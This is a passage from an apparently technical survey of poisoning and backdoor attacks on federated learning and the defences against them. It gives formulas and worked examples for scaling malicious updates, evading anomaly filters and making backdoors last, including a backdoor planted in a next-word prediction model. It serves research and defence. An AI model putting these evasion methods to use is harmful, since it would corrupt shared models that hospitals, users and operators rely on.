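| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% |

On a harder set of clothing images, the error rate under Krum rose from 16% to 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The attack was much less effective when the attackers guessed the wrong aggregation rule. For a simpler classifier, updates designed for the trimmed mean left Krum's error rate unchanged at 14%, while updates designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's from 12% to 15%. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues doubt that a participant would know the rule, but Fang and colleagues note that an operator might publish it to earn participants' trust.

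The Min-Max attack avoids the problem. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), reasoned that every robust rule distrusts updates that lie far from the others, so an attacker can stay safe under an unknown rule by staying close. The attacker starts from the average honest update $\bar\Delta$, picks a harmful direction $p$, such as the opposite of that average, and goes as far as it can:

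$$\max\; \gamma \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_k \lVert \bar\Delta + \gamma p - \Delta_k \rVert \le \max_{k,l} \lVert \Delta_k - \Delta_l \rVert$$

The false update cannot be further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In the seven-participant example, the most distant honest values are 4.0 apart, so the attacker can submit a value as low as −1.0, the value used there. A variant called Min-Sum instead limits the sum of the squared distances from the false update to the honest ones.

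Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared attacks by participants who could not see honest updates and had to estimate them from their own data. On CIFAR-10, Fang and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy by 11.8% and Baruch and colleagues' by 30.0%. Knowing the server's aggregation rule made little difference to Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own attacks, which reduced accuracy by 45.6% with that knowledge and 44.5% without it.

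Newer attacks are not always stronger. In *FedThief*, Zhang and Ye (2025) tested the attack of Baruch and colleagues, Min-Sum and a 2025 attack called FedGhost with 50 participants and evenly divided data. With 20 attackers and Bulyan as the aggregation rule, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 59.42% to 16.23% under the attack of Baruch and colleagues, 22.18% under Min-Sum and 49.52% under FedGhost. FedGhost did the least damage on CIFAR-10 under all six rules they tried. Plain averaging again kept more accuracy than any of the four robust rules in every CIFAR-10 test. However, Bulyan's guarantee covers only 11 attackers among 50, and none of these attacks used the kind of enormous update that defeats plain averaging.

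### Stricter filters

An aggregator with some clean data can test updates instead of only comparing them with one another. Fang and colleagues had the aggregator compute the global model with and without each update, measure the loss of both versions on 100 held-out images, and discard the $c$ updates that increased it most. With the trimmed mean, this lowered the error rate under attack from 23% to 12%, the same as with no attack. With Krum, it lowered the rate only from 72% to 58%.

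FLTrust, a 2021 defence by Cao and colleagues, also relies on clean data. The aggregator trains on it to get a reference update $\Delta_0$ and gives participant $k$ the weight $\max(0, \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0))$. An update at a right angle to the reference, or pointing away from it, gets zero weight. An honest hospital with unusual patients could lose its influence if the aggregator's sample contained no one like them.

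Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's defence, divide-and-conquer, needs no clean data. Attackers must push in a common direction to do much harm, so the aggregator finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes a fixed share of those that lie furthest along it. On CIFAR-10, the worst loss of accuracy was 6.1% with this defence, compared with 36.8% under earlier rules, even though the attacks included one that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had designed against it. The defence's guarantee assumes that participants have similar data. On a handwriting dataset where participants' data differed, it clearly outperformed the earlier rules only when attackers could not see honest updates.

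More recent papers propose both attacks and defences. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* describes Trapsetter, an attack that cuts accuracy by a further 8–10% compared with earlier attacks, and *EnCAgg* (2026) proposes a clustering rule against attackers who vary their poisoning. Because the papers use different datasets, models and numbers of attackers, their figures don't show which attack or defence is strongest.

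### Fake participants

The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all rely on honest participants outnumbering attackers. Fang and colleagues found that their attacks became effective when attackers made up more than about 10–15% of participants. Taking over that many real phones would be difficult, but an attacker may be able to register false participants, or sybils, if the federation does not check identities. A federation of hospitals that know one another is much less exposed.

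Sybils can attack without training data. In MPAF, an attack that Cao and Gong published in 2022, each sybil computes the difference between the current global model and a randomly chosen model, scales it up and sends it as an update. The sybils all use the same random model, which is useless, so their updates push the global model towards it.

*PoisonedFL* (2024) argues that MPAF and the attacks described above coordinate attackers within a round but not across rounds. An attacker who pushes a parameter up by 1 in one round and down by 1 in the next achieves nothing. When a filter has already weakened each push, the attacker needs all of them to go in the same direction. *PoisonedFL* therefore keeps the malicious updates consistent over many rounds, so that small pushes add up.

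Coordination can also give sybils away. FoolsGold, a defence that Fung and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares the directions of participants' updates and gives participant $k$ a weight proportional to

$$1 - \max_{l \ne k} \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_l)$$

FoolsGold gives a weight of zero to two participants whose updates point the same way, so it penalises the close agreement that Krum rewards. Baruch and colleagues observe that it depends on honest participants having different data. If their data were similar, FoolsGold would penalise them too. Differences in data therefore make sybils easier to spot, although they also help an attacker evade the median.

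### Free-riders and selfish attackers

A free-rider damages the model only by contributing nothing. If nine participants each send an update of 1.0 and a free-rider returns the global model unchanged, its update is 0 and the mean update is 0.9 instead of 1.0. A few more rounds of training would make up for that.

An update of exactly zero is easy to notice, so a free-rider has reason to disguise it. The free-rider could add random noise, or subtract the previous global model from the current one and send the difference as its own update. This difference is the average of earlier updates, so it would resemble a typical honest update more closely than many honest updates do, and a rule that removes outliers would probably keep it.

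Participants who sabotage the shared model ordinarily end up with the damaged model themselves. FedThief addresses this by having each attacker keep three models. The first tracks the global model, and the attacker uses it to make poisoned updates. The second is private, and the attackers train their private models together by sharing unpoisoned gradients among themselves. The third tracks only the poisoned updates, to estimate the damage they do. The attacker sets aside a fifth of its data to learn how best to combine the three models' predictions, then trains its private model to imitate the combination. Attackers can use FedThief with any poisoning method.

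When 20 of 50 participants used the attack of Baruch and colleagues against the Bulyan defense on CIFAR-10, the attackers' combined model reached 51.61% accuracy, while everyone else's fell to 16.23%. With ten attackers, the gap was much smaller, 50.53% to 46.27%. On handwritten digits under plain averaging, the gap was less than half a percentage point.

Much of the attackers' accuracy comes from their own data. When Zhang and Ye tested Min-Sum under plain averaging with 20 attackers, the private model alone reached 50.18% accuracy, and adding the other two models raised this to 55.99%. If everyone had been honest, all 50 participants would have had a model that was 61.28% accurate. The attackers therefore lose about five points of accuracy by attacking, which makes sense only if they care more about beating the other participants than about having a good model.

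## Participants who plant a backdoor

A participant who plants a backdoor wants the shared model to keep working, since an operator would not release a model that failed its tests. Those tests usually measure accuracy on held-out examples, which don't contain the trigger unless the aggregator already knows it. Fang and colleagues' filter, which discards the updates that most increase the loss on clean images, can miss a backdoor for the same reason. Researchers therefore report both ordinary accuracy and the *attack success rate*, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output.

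The trigger can be a small pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to an image. It can also be something that occurs naturally, such as green paint on a car or the opening words of a sentence. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call this a semantic backdoor and consider it more dangerous because the attacker does not have to modify the input. If a road-sign classifier learned to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign, every car using it would make that mistake wherever the advertisement appeared.

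### Model replacement

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to train on a mixture of correct and backdoored examples and return the result. This achieves little under federated averaging, because the other participants' updates dilute the attacker's and later rounds erase what remains of the backdoor. To counter the dilution, Bagdasaryan and colleagues scaled up the malicious update by the same factor that averaging would shrink it by.

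Suppose $m$ participants have equal weight and the attacker, participant $a$, wants the next global model to be $w^*$. The average update must then be $w^* - w_t$. As in untargeted poisoning, the attacker gets the average it wants by sending $m$ times that value minus the other updates:

$$\Delta_a = m(w^* - w_t) - \sum_{k \ne a} \Delta_k \approx m(w^* - w_t)$$

The approximation leaves out the honest updates, which the attacker cannot see. It works best late in training, when honest updates mostly cancel out.

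Suppose the attacker wants to move a single weight from its global value of 0.5 to 0.8 in a round with ten participants. If the other nine leave the weight unchanged, the attacker needs a change of 10 × 0.3 = 3.0, so it submits 3.5. The average is then (3.5 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.8. If it submitted 0.8, the average would be only 0.53.

When participants have unequal weights, the scaling factor is the total number of examples in the round divided by the attacker's number of examples (*Attack of the Tails*, 2020). An attacker who does not know the factor can increase it each round and check whether the backdoor appears in the next global model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that even a factor well below the exact one produced high backdoor accuracy.

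They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten of whom trained in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. Only the attacker had such photographs. For each backdoor, it trained on all but three of them, and the researchers tested the model on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of those three. After one attacker took part in one round, backdoor accuracy rose to almost 100%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy, and then gradually declined. Poisoning the training data alone did not plant the backdoor in a single round.

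Their other test used a model that predicts the next word, trained on posts by 83,293 Reddit users. One backdoor made it complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". With model replacement, an attacker who controlled 0.01% of the participants, about eight people, achieved an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. Poisoning the data instead required far more attackers, about 2,000 (2.5%) according to the results section or 400 according to the introduction.

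### Clipping and noise

A replacement update is unusually large, so the aggregator can limit its effect by clipping updates to a maximum size $M$, as in differential privacy:

$$\Delta_k \;\to\; \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1, \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / M)}$$

If the aggregator clips each change to 0.5 in the example above, the attacker's 3.0 becomes 0.5 and the average moves by only 0.05, to 0.55. The attacker would need six such rounds to reach 0.8, even if honest participants did nothing to reverse the change.

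*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, 30 of whom trained in each round. One attacker took part in every round and tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. The attacker knew the size limit and kept its enlarged update within it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a size below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise after clipping weakened the backdoor further. Sun and colleagues call this "weak" differential privacy because the noise is less than a meaningful privacy guarantee would normally need.

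Bagdasaryan and colleagues found clipping and noise less effective. In their word-prediction task, which had 1,000 participants per round, the backdoor still worked when 5% of them were attackers. Clipping or noise strong enough to stop the backdoor also made the model much worse at ordinary prediction.

Clipping also does little against an attacker who doesn't need a large update. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) retested many attacks and defences under common conditions. Its CIFAR-10 tests used 100 participants, ten of them controlled by the attacker, and the aggregator selected ten participants at random each round. When the attacker's participants sent enlarged updates in a single round, clipping reduced the attack's success rate from 99.4% to zero. When they sent ordinary-sized updates each time they were selected over 300 rounds, clipping reduced it only from 58.2% to 48.9%.

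Secure aggregation makes clipping harder too, because the aggregator cannot see individual updates and so cannot measure their size. Participants would have to clip their own updates and prove that they had done so. Sun and colleagues considered efficient proofs of this kind an open research problem.

### Making the update look honest

An attacker who expects the aggregator to look for anomalies can train its model to avoid them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' *constrain-and-scale* method minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

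$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ measures mistakes on both ordinary and backdoored examples, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$ measures whatever the aggregator treats as suspicious, such as distance from the global model. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the update harder to detect but usually weakens the backdoor. The method assumes the attacker knows how the detector works. If the detector checks only the size of an update, the attacker can train without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$ and then scale the update up to the permitted size.

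Bhagoji and colleagues published a related attack in 2019 that trains faster on the backdoored examples. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who were defending a competing method, say the faster training makes the backdoor fade unless the attacker takes part in every round. *Attack of the Tails* uses projected gradient descent, in which the attacker trains its model while repeatedly moving it back to within a fixed distance of the global model. The attacker can then enlarge the update, as in model replacement.

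*Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) swaps layers between an honest model and a backdoored one to find the few layers the backdoor depends on. The attacker then concentrates on those layers, which leaves less for a detector to find in the rest of the update.

Noise that participants add for differential privacy can also hide a backdoor. In RING, an attack described in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026), each malicious update resembles an honest update with privacy noise, but the malicious updates combine to form the backdoor. RING evaded all six defences that the paper tested on four image and text datasets. Other defences partly worked, but they significantly reduced accuracy or privacy.

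### Making the backdoor last

Once the attacker leaves, honest training gradually removes the backdoor, and it does so faster when honest participants' data resembles the triggered inputs. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, the green-car backdoor did worse than the striped-wall one, perhaps because green cars look more like the cars in other participants' photographs. Backdoors planted very early in training also faded quickly, because honest updates were still large enough to overwrite them.

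*Attack of the Tails* therefore uses *edge cases*, inputs that honest participants are unlikely to have. An attacker can fit a statistical model to estimate how common each candidate input is and discard the common ones. Whether edge cases make a backdoor last longer depends on the data. On handwritten characters, Dao and colleagues found that an edge-case backdoor kept a success rate above 50% for 198 rounds after the attack ended, versus 48 for a fixed pixel pattern. On CIFAR-10, the pattern lasted 263 rounds, while the edge-case backdoor barely reached 50% even during the attack.

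Neurotoxin, published in 2022, instead restricts the attacker's update to parameters that change little during honest training, where later updates are less likely to overwrite the backdoor. Dao and colleagues found that this worked less well when the attackers had different training data. Each attacker then chose different parameters, and together they covered more of those that honest participants were changing. Dao and colleagues also criticise the original evaluation for using the same data to train and test the backdoor.

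If the aggregator applies only a tenth of the average update in each round, rather than all of it, a backdoor takes longer to establish but also longer to fade. Dao and colleagues recommend applying between 40% and 60%.

### Splitting the trigger

Xie and colleagues published the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) in 2020. Several participants each train on one piece of a trigger, and the finished model responds when all the pieces appear together. Xie and colleagues reported that this was more effective, longer-lasting and harder to detect than one attacker using the whole trigger. Chen and colleagues repeat the claim about effectiveness in their 2026 paper.

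However, the comparison changed the number of attackers as well as the trigger, since DBA used four attackers and the alternative used one. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with a whole one used by the same attackers. They made that comparison in 875 training runs. Most runs had 100 participants, ten of whom trained in each round. The attackers could take part for 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds with only honest participants.

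Using more attackers raised the backdoor's success rate in every configuration, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the split and unsplit triggers had the same opportunity for tuning.

Lian and colleagues also recreated an experiment from the DBA paper in which the attackers sent enlarged updates one after another, in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger's success rate was still 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker who had sent one update, which matches the original finding. But four attackers using the whole trigger had a success rate 22.8 points higher than the single attacker's, and one attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of the four attackers' rate. Most of DBA's apparent advantage therefore came from sending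 more malicious updates.

DBA did even worse in Dao and colleagues' tests, reaching 37.8% on CIFAR-10 compared with 58.2% for a whole pattern with the same number of pixels. They attribute this to random selection, which rarely puts all the attackers in the same round. When they forced the attackers to take part together, as Xie and colleagues had, DBA performed better.

Splitting the trigger can still help the attacker if the pieces are far apart. When Lian and colleagues put them in the four corners of the image, the split trigger outperformed the whole one by up to 18.5 points after 100 honest rounds, although they describe these additional runs as exploratory. In models trained on the split trigger, the most effective single piece typically achieved 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. An operator who tests a repaired model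 only with the full trigger could therefore miss pieces that still work.

### Triggers that adapt to the model

In A3FL, published in 2023, the attacker keeps adjusting the trigger pattern as the global model changes, so that the model continues to respond to it. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the attackers altered 20 of every 64 training examples during a 300-round attack. A3FL's success rate averaged 96.9% over the last 30 rounds of the attack and stayed above 50% for 299 of the 300 honest rounds that followed. On small greyscale images of handwritten characters, which leave less room for adjusting a pattern, it reached 60.1% and lasted 40 rounds.

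These results come from a corrected version of A3FL. The original code allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became significantly less effective once Dao and colleagues fixed the error.

IBA, which trains a separate network to generate triggers, reached a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10. Some of that success did not depend on poisoning. Dao and colleagues observed success rates of up to 60% before the attackers had altered any update, because the optimised triggers exploited features that the honestly trained model had already learned, as an evasion attack does. Removing every malicious update would not prevent this part of the attack.

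### Filters and clustering

Aggregators can also try to identify and discard malicious updates. FLAME groups similar updates, discards the outliers, then clips the rest and adds noise. DeepSight examines the submitted models for signs of a backdoor before grouping them. Multi-Krum averages several updates that Krum would score best. BackdoorIndicator tests each submitted model on a task based on unusual data. The table shows average success rates over the last 30 rounds of the attack in Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, with clipping for comparison.

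| Defence | Fixed pattern | DBA | Edge case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 37.8% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Clipping | 48.9% | 9.5% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 100% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 68.2% | 24.3% | 49.7% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 3.4% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6% | 2.1% | 24.4% | 17.2% | 100% |

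FLAME and DeepSight rely on backdoored updates falling outside the main group. When attackers make only small changes and honest participants have varied data, the outliers often come from honest participants. Only 4.1% of the updates that FLAME discarded in the fixed-pattern test were malicious, although attackers made up 10% of participants. Discarding so many honest participants' updates may explain why the backdoor was more effective with FLAME than with no defence.

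Multi-Krum performed better, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates to expect in each round, which a real aggregator would not have. BackdoorIndicator cut A3FL's success rate to 17.2% and caught 93.5% of the malicious updates, although Dao and colleagues conclude that A3FL defeats every detector. It did so by also discarding many honest updates. Only 12.9% of the updates it flagged were malicious.

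Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, propose a filter that adjusts its sensitivity in each round. The aggregator first scales the updates to a common size. It then measures how much they vary in direction, using the variance $D_t$ of their cosine distances from the average update. (Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two updates.) From this it calculates an exponent $\varphi_t$, with $\kappa$ and $\varphi_{\max}$ set in advance:

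$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\,e^{-\kappa D_t}$$

The aggregator raises the magnitude of every number in an update to the power $\varphi_t$ and keeps its sign. With an exponent of 2, values of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, so the ratio between them grows from 4 to 16. This makes a backdoor that relies on a few prominent parameters easier to detect. The aggregator keeps the exponent close to 1 when the updates already vary widely, to avoid exaggerating harmless differences between honest participants.

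FAROS then selects a *core set*, the updates with the smallest total distance to all the others. It averages the core set and keeps the updates closest to that average. An earlier filter called Scope started from a single update, so one bad choice could make it filter incorrectly.

Hu and colleagues tested FAROS with 200 participants, 20 in each round. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of model replacement from 65.21% to 0.52% and that of constrain-and-scale from 13.88% to 3.43%. For the edge-case attack with projected gradient descent, the rate fell from 63.65% to 2.67% according to the main table, but the final figure in the text is 4.67%. Scope's figure was 5.12%, so it is unclear how much FAROS improved on Scope. All three attacks date from 2018 to 2020, and the tests did not include DBA, Neurotoxin or A3FL.

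FAROS assumes that most participants in each round are honest and that the updates most similar to the rest come from honest participants. The second assumption can fail even when the first holds. Suppose six of the 20 updates are malicious and identical, and all other pairs of updates are at a cosine distance of 0.9 because honest participants have very different data. Each malicious update has a total distance to the others of 14 × 0.9 = 12.6, while each honest one has 19 × 0.9 = 17.1, so the malicious updates would enter the core set first. An attacker might also submit one very different update as a decoy, which would increase $D_t$ and make the filter less sensitive to the rest.

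*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) describes FedMAST, a defence based on the premise that attackers can learn to evade any single measure of suspicion. FedMAST compares several measures, including the size and direction of updates, and tracks how they change together from round to round. An attacker who makes an update look normal by one measure may still leave inconsistencies among the others.

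## What poisoning achieves when few participants are compromised

Most of the poisoning experiments described so far gave the attacker between 10% and 40% of the participants, and some let the attacker choose when they took part. Researchers disagree about what these results mean for deployed systems. Some argue that nobody could compromise so many phones, and that random selection would keep a smaller number of compromised phones out of most rounds. Others reply that a backdoor may need only one malicious update, and that many federations are easier to attack than one that trains a phone keyboard.

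### The cost of compromising phones

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that untargeted poisoning poses little threat to large deployments. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had designed the Min-Max attack, and their two co-authors worked at Google.

Published attacks assumed that up to 25% of participants were malicious. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. Buying them would cost more than $6 billion at the paper's estimate of $25 each. An attacker could instead rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or spread malware through a popular app, but would have to avoid detection and update the attack whenever the target app changed. People with those skills could use them for bank fraud instead. An insider at the target app's developer might compromise a large share of the phones running it, but could probably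 control the aggregator too.

Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore consider it realistic for an attacker to falsify updates from at most 0.01% of participants, which requires breaking into their devices, or to poison the data of at most 0.1%. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised phones. The table shows the model's accuracy at these limits when the aggregator uses plain averaging.

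| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data (0.1%) | Falsified updates (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper's detailed results give different losses for handwriting, about five points from poisoned data and two from falsified updates. With clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack at these limits caused a loss of more than about one point on any dataset. Clipping takes the least computation of the three, so Shejwalkar and colleagues question whether deployed systems need anything more complex.

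The results for plain averaging are less reassuring than they look, because they record the highest accuracy the model reached in any round and ignore damage after that. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that a single enormous update ruins an averaged model as soon as the aggregator selects the attacker. If three of 34,000 participants are malicious and 50 train in each round, the aggregator selects an attacker once every 227 rounds on average. The operator could return to an earlier version of the model, but could not train it much further. If 5,000 phones trained in each round and 0.01% of all phones were malicious, about 39% of rounds would include an attacker. Plain averaging would then fail quickly, and the operator would need at least clipping.

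### How often random selection picks an attacker

Chen and colleagues also argue that researchers overestimate how often attackers can take part. If $C$ of $N$ participants are compromised and the aggregator draws $m$ of them at random, the chance that exactly $j$ attackers take part is

$$P(j) = \binom{C}{j}\binom{N-C}{m-j} \Big/ \binom{N}{m}$$

Take 100 participants, of whom ten train in each round. With five compromised, the chance that none of them takes part is

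$$\frac{90 \cdot 89 \cdot 88 \cdot 87 \cdot 86}{100 \cdot 99 \cdot 98 \cdot 97 \cdot 96} \approx 0.58$$

so at least one takes part in about 42% of rounds.

| Compromised participants | At least one in a round | At least four in a round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 42% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 67% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 90% | 11% |
| 69 | nearly 100% | 99% |

Chen and colleagues put the number needed for a 99% chance of at least four attackers at 71, which is correct if the aggregator can draw the same participant twice in a round. If it cannot, the number is 69, which is just as implausible.

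Random selection makes it hard for attackers to act together, but it doesn't keep them out. With five compromised participants, at least one would be selected in about 208 of 500 rounds. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attack lasting five consecutive rounds has a 0.001% chance, but that is the chance that one particular participant is selected in all of five particular rounds. With five compromised participants, the chance that at least one is selected in each of five given rounds is 1.2%, and the chance of such a streak occurring at some point in 500 rounds is about 98%.

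Small rounds can also undermine robust aggregation, because the median gives no protection in a round where most participants are attackers. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) warns that attackers may form a majority in some rounds even when they are a minority overall. If 20 of 100 participants are compromised and each round draws ten at random, at least six of the ten are attackers in only 0.4% of rounds, but there is about an 86% chance that this happens at least once in 500 rounds.

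### Tests under more realistic conditions

Chen and colleagues identify three gaps between research and practice, one of which is the threat model. Besides assuming too many attackers that take part in too many rounds, some attacks require access to honest participants' updates. An attacker that waits for those updates, or spends a long time optimising its own, may miss the round's deadline.

Many experiments also lack the heterogeneity of real deployments. They use simple images, identical devices and reliable connections, while real participants have different kinds of data, run at different speeds and sometimes fail to return an update.

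The last gap concerns metrics. Papers on backdoors often report the attack success rate in the final round, which can be misleading if the rate fluctuates. Chen and colleagues instead take the mean over the last 10% of rounds, $R$, which they call backdoor specificity accuracy (BSA), and measure how much the rate varies (BSV):

$$\text{BSA} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} \text{asr}_t, \qquad \text{BSV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} (\text{asr}_t - \text{BSA})^2}$$

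An attack whose success rate alternates between 90% and 10% could score either in the final round, but its BSA is 50% and its BSV is 40 points. The evaluation also measures accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Their software, TFLlib, simulates all of this. They used 100 participants, ten per round, and compromised between 1% and 10% of them. The tasks covered images (CIFAR-10 and handwritten characters), text (IMDB film reviews and AGNews articles) and tables (Purchase100 shopping records and Texas100 hospital records). Training lasted 2,000 rounds for images and 500 for the others. The aggregator used federated averaging with no defence against poisoning.

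Under ideal conditions, several backdoor attacks came close to complete success on many datasets. Under practical conditions, the results varied much more:

- **Images and text:** several attacks still had high success rates on CIFAR-10, IMDB and AGNews. The stronger attacks on the two text datasets also did little harm to ordinary accuracy. On both image datasets, success rates could fluctuate widely.
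- **Hospital records:** the edge-case attack worked consistently, while DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin were much less successful.
- **Shopping records:** DBA had a high success rate at one share of attackers, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point. Model replacement was largely ineffective.

Adding attackers did not reliably help. On the shopping records, for example, DBA's success rate rose and fell as the number of attackers grew.

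These tests show that heterogeneity can weaken a backdoor, but they do not show how much protection random selection adds. Chen and colleagues name random selection as a cause of the difference, yet they define the ideal and practical settings only by how much the participants' data, devices and connections vary. Model replacement may instead have performed poorly because they rule out enlarged updates as too conspicuous. Without enlargement, the attack is little more than ordinary training on backdoored data. Chen and colleagues leave the scaling factors and several other attack settings unspecified.

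TFLlib also includes untargeted attacks, but the paper omits their results because they are incomplete. It therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Shejwalkar and colleagues' measurements, which cover only untargeted attacks. Even TFLlib's smallest share of attackers, 1%, is 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for falsified updates.

### What the platforms provide

Chen and colleagues also surveyed 14 federated learning platforms, nine from industry and five from universities. Only three list a robust aggregation rule, such as Krum or Bulyan, and seven list secure aggregation.

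| | Robust aggregation listed | No robust aggregation listed |
|---|---|---|
| **Secure aggregation listed** | IBM FL, Flower | FATE, MindSpore, PaddleFL, FedScale, FedML |
| **No secure aggregation listed** | FederatedScope | TensorFlow Federated, FLUTE, PySyft, FedLearner, FedLab, PFLlib |

The survey may undercount defences. It lists none for FedML, although *FedSecurity* (2023) describes a FedML add-on that simulates attacks and defences. Platforms that offer both robust and secure aggregation may not be able to use them together, because robust rules such as Krum have to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

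Chen and colleagues attribute the limited use of robust aggregation rules to their complexity and the resources they require. Shejwalkar and colleagues find that clipping is a sufficient defense, but if most operators use plain averaging, they would have to enable clipping to benefit from it.

### Backdoors that need few appearances

The case for robustness is weaker for backdoors than for untargeted poisoning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor by model replacement with only one attacker in one round. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, while untargeted mislabelling has no effect even on an unprotected model.

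Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DOPA*, tested an attacker with a single participant and no knowledge of the aggregator's defences. The aggregator selected 10% of participants at random in each of 50 rounds, so the attacker could expect to take part five times. To imitate the variety among honest participants, the attacker trained several copies of the global model on different parts of its own data and at different learning rates, then adjusted the trigger until it worked on all the copies. In tests on two image datasets with 12 defences, the success rate was 70–100% in most scenarios. As with IBA, some of this success may be due to the optimised trigger alone, without any poisoning.

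A lone attacker also has trouble keeping a backdoor in place. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that a single participant's backdoor may fade over later rounds, and calls model replacement less realistic. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports durable backdoors with 10% of participants compromised, but that would be 100 million phones in a federation the size of Gboard's.

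### Federations of a few organisations

Selecting participants at random offers no protection when all of them train in every round, as hospitals and banks usually do. One compromised organisation in a federation of four is already 25% of the participants.

*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) simulated four agencies training a model to detect crimes and accidents in surveillance video. The compromised agency, which had plenty of data, labelled incidents filmed in low light as normal. As in Neurotoxin, it changed only parameters that honest training rarely alters. When it attacked intermittently, the model missed an average of 56.7% of low-light incidents at the attack's peak, while overall accuracy fell by less than two points. After the attack ended, the miss rate stayed above 25% for an average of 336 rounds. Attacking continuously raised the peak to 77.1% but reduced overall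 accuracy by about 7.5 points, making the attack easier to notice.

Some of those misses may be ordinary errors, since an unpoisoned model would presumably also struggle with dark footage. Even so, the experiment shows why a low percentage of compromised participants does not mean a small federation is safe.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such attacks unlikely for a different reason. Banks and hospitals sign contracts and maintain their software professionally, so an attacker would have to break into one and stay there throughout training, or persuade it to risk legal action. The researchers did not test this claim, but they did test the case where an organisation is honest and some of its customers supply poisoned data, and found that the poisoning had no effect even under plain averaging.

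### Fake participants

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that operators can keep out fake participants. Where they cannot, one computer can imitate many phones.

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares the two approaches. It assumes that a hijacked device costs $1 and that only 1% of such devices run the target application and hold real data, so a compromised participant costs $100 and a fake one $1. It also tests a mixture, in which the attacker trains an image generator on data from a few compromised participants and gives the generated images to fake participants. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 when about 20% of participants were malicious and the aggregator used the median.

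| Malicious participants | Assumed cost | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.78% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.29% |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.49% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.61% |

Random guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy. With just one compromised real participant, the fake participants were nearly as effective as the most expensive attack. However, the federation had only about 1,000 honest participants, and a larger one would require more fakes. The prices are assumptions, but this mixed attack would remain far cheaper even if they were several times higher.

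Mozaffari and colleagues accept that Gboard and Siri have protections against large numbers of fake participants, but warn that applications built on third-party software may not. Identity checks would not stop malware on genuine devices. *XFED* (2026) considers such malware a more realistic way to control a large share of participants than enrolling fake ones, and proposes an attack in which each infected device creates its own harmful update without contacting the others.

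## Membership inference by participants and by the aggregator

A participant can harm the others without damaging the shared model, by using it to work out whether a particular record was in their training data. This is called membership inference. The answer can be sensitive even when the attacker already has the record. If several clinics train a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a man's record was in the training data learns that he has HIV. An aggregator can attempt the same attack and usually does better, because it sees every participant's update.

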